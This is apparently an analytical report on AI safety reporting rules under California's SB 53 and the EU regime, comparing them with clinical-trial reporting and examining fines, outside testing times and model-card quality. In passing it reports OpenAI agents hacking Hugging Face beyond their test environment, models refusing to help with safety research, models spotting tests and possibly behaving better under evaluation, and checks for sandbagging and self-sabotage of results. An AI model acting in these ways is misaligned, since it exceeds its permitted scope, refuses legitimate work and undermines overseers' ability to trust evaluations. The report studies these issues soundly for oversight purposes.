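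LawAI explains why in its legal analysis of the incident. The Act recognises four kinds of critical incident. Three clearly did not apply, because they require harm on the scale of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

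KQED reported that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. OpenAI was therefore testing their hacking ability and not their willingness to deceive it, so the exception for tests might not apply. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just went unnoticed, and whether the attack increased the risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines it. LawAI thinks the incident may have met some of the conditions but doubts that it met all of them, and criticises the high threshold for a duty to report that imposes little burden.

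A lower threshold would not have required OpenAI to report the attack before the company noticed it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when a company discovers it. This rewards poor monitoring, because companies don't have to report incidents they haven't discovered.

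### Who checks the reports

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex began with a small watchdog group reading documents, and the victim of an attack prompted the inquiry into Hugging Face. Neither began with a routine inspection. SB 53 does not require regular outside audits of a company's compliance, and no official has to confirm that a report is complete before the model goes on sale.

When a company launches a model to the public, anyone can look on its website to see whether it has published a report. Checking whether the report is accurate requires access to the company's tests and records.

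The attorney general can demand records, but his suit suggests that getting them is slow. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says it still does not know how many attacks there were, because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. The figure of more than 80 incidents came out through this inquiry, which suggests that an official's direct questions can reveal things that published reports do not.

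Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 requires developers to set up channels for staff to report dangers and to tell covered staff about their rights. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, unlike a member of the public who thinks a report is false. This protection could help expose a misleading report, but only if someone inside the company knows about the problem and is willing to risk their career.

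Ziosi and others, in the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, describe the Act as a way to collect evidence for later policy and want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Senator Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the Act's effectiveness. He also predicted that outside audits, which his earlier bill SB 1047 had included, could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

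European officials have stronger powers than Californian ones, but outsiders are even less likely to see those powers used. Four months after the AI Office's enforcement powers began, no fine for a late Model Report was publicly known, though that is a short time to investigate a company and fine it. If a company delivered a confidential report late and the office settled the matter with a phone call, the public would probably never hear about it.

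### Late results from clinical trials

One year of AI reports is too little to show how well companies obey a publication deadline, but medicine has a longer record. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to submit their results to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Sponsors must also register the trials, so researchers can identify which results are due and count the missing ones.

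Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that were probably subject to the law and ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors reported results for 13.4% of them within a year, and for 38.3% by September 2013. A more detailed government rule, in force from January 2017, clarified which trials were covered and what sponsors had to submit.

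In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (*Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured whether sponsors obeyed that rule. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and selected the trials whose results were due, leaving out those with official permission to report later. They counted a trial as reported once the sponsor had submitted its results, even if the register was still checking them, so they did not blame sponsors for the register's delays.

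| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share of 4,209 due |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Sponsors therefore missed the deadline for 59% of the trials. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit, and compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. The compliance rate was still about three times the one that Anderson and colleagues found. The two studies selected their trials differently, so the comparison is rough, but a clearer rule and public attention may have helped even without fines.

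The law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seek a fine of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, and up to another $10,000 for each day a violation continued beyond 30 days after a formal notice. The agency sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By the end of 2022, it had still not fined anyone.

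Compliance was not much better in a later group of trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department audited 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported in Accordance With Federal Requirements* found that only about half had met the requirements. The institutes had continued to fund new research by people who had not reported their earlier results, though they could have used that money as leverage without going to court.

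#### Where the comparison fails

AI developers will probably meet their deadlines more often than the sponsors of clinical trials did. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors that were neither companies nor part of the US government, a group that includes many universities. The odds were almost twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Large sponsors can employ staff who know the rules. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of large companies, so California has a much easier group to supervise than the FDA does.

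The sponsor of a drug trial reports after the trial has finished, when it may gain little from doing so, especially if the drug failed. An AI company has to finish its report just when it wants to launch a product, with journalists and competitors watching. This timing should make the company less likely to forget the report, but it also makes the company more eager to launch without one.

Trials are easier to police in other ways. Sponsors enter their results in a standard form, and the register's staff check them before publication, whereas an AI company writes its report in its own format. No public register covers AI models in training or internal use, so outsiders cannot list the reports that might be due on them. The record on clinical trials is therefore a better guide to quarterly reports on internal models, which no launch would prompt, than to release-day reports. It suggests that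 a quarterly reporting rule would need a public list of the reports due and an agency that starts enforcing it long before 13 years have passed.

### The fine in hours of revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 17.5 hours of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer. Such a company has revenue of about $1.37 million a day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or roughly $960 million a day.

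| Company | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Just above California's threshold, $500 million a year | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours |
| Hypothetical developer, $60 billion a year | $164 million | 9 minutes |
| Alphabet in 2024, about $350 billion a year | $960 million | 90 seconds |

The EU's maximum fine, at 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue, or more for a small company.

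Suppose the hypothetical developer has a new model ready but needs one more day to finish the report, and the model will bring in 1% of its revenue. Waiting a day would cost it about $1.6 million in sales, assuming customers do not just buy a day later. Launching without the report would cost at most $1 million if a court treated the missing report as a single violation, and nothing if the attorney general did not sue. A company that considered only these costs would therefore launch without the report.

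Revenue is not profit, and one missing report could lead to more than one violation, so breaking the law may cost more than it appears to. OpenAI publicly answered the Midas Project even though no official had accused the company of anything, which suggests it cared about more than a $1 million fine.

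## How much a report written to a deadline tells its readers

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published on time since California's deadline took effect, but a report published on time can still contain little detail. Greenblatt expects staff to write worse reports when a launch depends on them. Outsiders can't watch staff write the reports, but companies and outside evaluators sometimes publish how long the testing took.

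### How long outside testers had

The most convenient list of these times is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the figures need confirming. METR and Anthropic have each confirmed one of the most important figures. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days. The list leaves out models for which nobody disclosed a testing time, so it may not represent the whole industry.

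Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The next table compares that figure with several testing times, counted without weekends. The rows on the longest access are based on what companies told the Future of Life Institute for its July 2026 index.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Documented time | Working days | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
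| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days | 6, if these were calendar days | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 | 25% |
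| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Whoever had the longest access | Over two weeks, at most three | 10 to 15 | 50% to 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Whoever had the longest access | Over two weeks, at most three | 10 to 15 | 50% to 75% |

GPT-5 came closest. METR's access to the model began on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before its release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR kept that access until then.

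METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", only partly because of the time METR had. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5 and let METR examine the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR would have learned less from three weeks with only the model's answers. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credits greater access and better testing methods.

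In three working days, the UK institute tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. But the institute tried only a limited number of scenarios and did not look at other kinds of sabotage. When shown a pair of conversations, Opus 4.6 could also pick out the test 80% of the time, so it may have behaved better in the tests than it would in real use.

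Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, ten days before launch. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken a long time to develop, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. The UK institute, using different tests, had seen such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions. With more time, the two groups might have learned why their impressions differed. Anthropic published its report on time and disclosed this gap by printing Apollo's statement that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

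OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). METR published its findings on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public. Because OpenAI released the model to trusted partners first, everyone else had time to read an outside evaluation before they could use it. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's posts on both this model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

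### Whether the report or the launch causes the rush

There is little reason to blame California's law for short testing times, which predate it. METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven to test GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5, released before the law took effect, and three working days with Opus 4.6, released after it, but the US institute had about a week with each.

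The comparison does not entirely rule out harm from release-day reports, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already choosing to publish many of their reports at launch. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test. Google published the model's first card after the launch, so the card was not delaying it, yet Google still gave the UK institute no time with the model before release.

In an invented example, a company has a finished model 10 working days before launch and needs the last three to add the outside testers' results to its report, so the testers get seven days. If the report were due 30 days after release, they could work until launch and get 10 days, half of the 20 that the EU Code recommends. The later deadline would therefore add three of the 13 days the testers lack. To supply the other 10, the company would have to give them access earlier or launch later.

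Testing can continue after launch. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its release. Their results from those six weeks could improve the report and the safeguards but came too late to affect the decision to launch.

The company's staff are short of time too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests of Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use such work to distort its own results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence of such goals. But it warned that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand while "development timelines remain compressed". It attributed this problem to the pace of development rather than the date of the report. Publishing the report later would not have fixed a faulty test that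 the company had already relied on when it decided to launch.

Companies can have more evidence ready by launch if they test earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Results from that stage are ready well before launch, although the company may have to repeat some of the tests on the final version.

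### Four reports from 2026

The Future of Life Institute summarised what several companies had reported about their leading models by 3 June 2026. The sections on cyberattacks are the easiest to compare, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all tested for similar abilities. The page counts below cover the passages the institute cites.

| Model | Pages on cyberattacks | Tests | Outside testers named for this area | Conclusion |
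|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 35 hacking challenges, 1,507 known software flaws, attacks on the Firefox browser | UK AI Security Institute | Roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | Hacking challenges, known flaws, 15 simulated networks, attacks on well-protected real software | Irregular, the US and UK institutes | "High" but not "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, plus 3 in a report on Gemini 3 Pro | 50 hacking challenges and a harder set of complete attacks | None; the institute lists three testers for all risk areas together | Above Google's alert threshold, below its critical level |
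| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16 | Hacking challenges, realistic attacks, deceiving people, refusals, insecure code | Irregular | Moderate risk |

Each company reported its results and described its methods, including the software tools it gave the model, but some results were more informative than others. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the hacking challenges on the first attempt, and Anthropic admitted that the latest models solve nearly all tests of this kind. Readers can therefore learn little from the score about how much more dangerous the model is than its predecessor. The Firefox test was more useful because it showed clear differences between models. Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 but did much worse than Mythos Preview.

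OpenAI gave the clearest reason for its rating. GPT-5.5 was better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws, but could not on its own produce a complete, working attack against well-protected real targets. Readers can disagree with that standard or ask for stronger tests. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse at cyber tasks with its Deep Think mode, which gives the model more time to reason, than without it. Readers could not have learned this from a simple risk level.

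These reports lacked the slowest kind of test, the human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with the model's help than without it. Anthropic ran two such trials for Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. The institute found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark, and no randomised trial in OpenAI's reports since GPT-5. Tight schedules may have left too little time for these trials, since researchers have to recruit participants and wait for them to finish. Anthropic may also have thought another trial unnecessary, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed.

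The institute also looked for independent experts who had checked a company's own dangerous-capability tests, and found no mention of any at the nine companies it graded. The outsiders in the table ran their own tests, which can support or contradict a company's conclusion but do not show whether the company ran its tests properly.

### Why page count is a poor measure

Comparing reports by page count alone can be misleading. Meta wrote three times as many pages on cyberattacks as Anthropic did, but partly because it covered more subjects. Google wrote only one page, but an earlier report explains its methods.

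A report is better judged by whether an outsider can follow its argument. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and thought them stronger when readers could trace the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Meta did this well for chemical and biological weapons. It reported that Muse Spark had probably reached its high-risk category without safeguards, then argued that several layers of protection reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so readers can question the capability tests and the safeguards separately. Samadi warns that a report as comprehensive as Meta's can also lead readers to trust it before they understand its limits.

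A checklist measures content better than a page count does. Mamirov and colleagues used a checklist to assess 100 Hugging Face model cards for models of many types and sizes, marking each of 11 topics as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand what happens inside the model.

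Some of these models may have been too weak or specialised to need much safety testing, so a missing section is not always a failing. A model card on Hugging Face is normally on the page where people download the model, so readers usually have it when they need it, but it often contains little about safety.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models automatically. Their program searched the web for public documents about each model, and three language models voted on how fully the documents covered each topic. Deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% for child safety.

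The exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to check every new report for missing topics, but it could not rely on the scores to judge the quality of the tests. xAI scored about 80%, among the best in the study, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave it a D- for risk assessment. Mamirov and colleagues checked whether public documents covered a topic in detail, while the reviewers judged how rigorous and comprehensive the company's assessment was.

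### What changed after publication

If companies rush their release-day reports, they will probably need to correct them often. This is easy to check for Anthropic, which lists corrections at the front of its system cards.

Anthropic corrected the card for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day it released the model. It had written that the only puzzles it used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training puzzles, but it had also used the public test puzzles. The scores it reported came from puzzles it had not used in training. The mistake looks like a product of haste.

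The last listed correction to the Opus 4.6 card came on 6 March 2026, 29 days after release. Anthropic had improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in a test of web research, so it lowered the model's score on that test from 83.97% to 83.73%. A report due one day later, 30 days after release, could have included the new figure, but readers would have waited a month for a change of about a quarter of a percentage point.

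None of the corrections listed in the Opus 4.6 card changed Anthropic's conclusions about dangerous capabilities. This is decent evidence for publishing early and correcting later, though the list can include only mistakes that someone noticed.

Later additions were more valuable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the separate sabotage report that Anthropic added soon after releasing Opus 4.6. Among other claims, METR examined Anthropic's view that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's assessment. Such a review is hard to finish by launch day because the reviewer needs at least a nearly finished report.

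According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its other evaluations, of o1-preview and GPT-4o, on 12 September 2024 and 7 August 2024 respectively. The first came out on the day the model launched and the second 86 days after launch. Evaluators can do more with more time, but the dates alone do not show that METR did.

Giving a company extra time does not guarantee a fuller report. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after the model's launch, so launch-day pressure cannot explain why the card had so little detail.

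### Who has used the reports

Most known users of safety reports are specialists. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used them, along with other evidence, to grade companies, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. METR used the Opus 4.6 system card as evidence in its review of the sabotage report. The Midas Project used OpenAI's release-day report to dispute the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex.

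Readers can also use one company's report to check another's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had not explained exactly what one of its safety scores measured. Anthropic had published a score for the older GPT-5.4 in its Opus 4.7 card, so thezvi combined the two reports and estimated that GPT-5.5 would do about as well as GPT-5.4 or modestly worse. This only works if several companies publish comparable results.

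Criticism of a report can be useful even when the critic supports the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi read the model's card and agreed that Anthropic was right to release it, but thought the company's process was breaking down and would not reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic had itself admitted that Opus 4.6 did so well on its cyber tests that they could no longer track progress. By July 2026, Anthropic had added two new cyber benchmarks to its card for Opus 5. It did not credit outside critics for the change, and it had already planned to develop harder tests.

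Reports have had a clearer effect on the companies that write them. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for more capable frontier models, and it kept that promise with Opus 4.6. In an earlier audit, the UK institute had found models refusing to help with safety research. Anthropic designed a test around this problem, and Opus 4.6 did better on it. The institute's findings could have had the same effect even if Anthropic had kept them private.

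It is much harder to find a hospital or bank that postponed or limited its use of a model because of a safety report. Companies seldom announce such decisions, so some may have gone unreported. Mamirov and colleagues believe that hospitals, schools and public agencies lack a clear view of the risks, partly because the information is scattered and inconsistent. Many of these organisations probably depend on specialists to read the reports for them. If a specialist needs a week to work through a 200-page card, a warning in it may not reach customers until a week after launch, even if the developer published on time.
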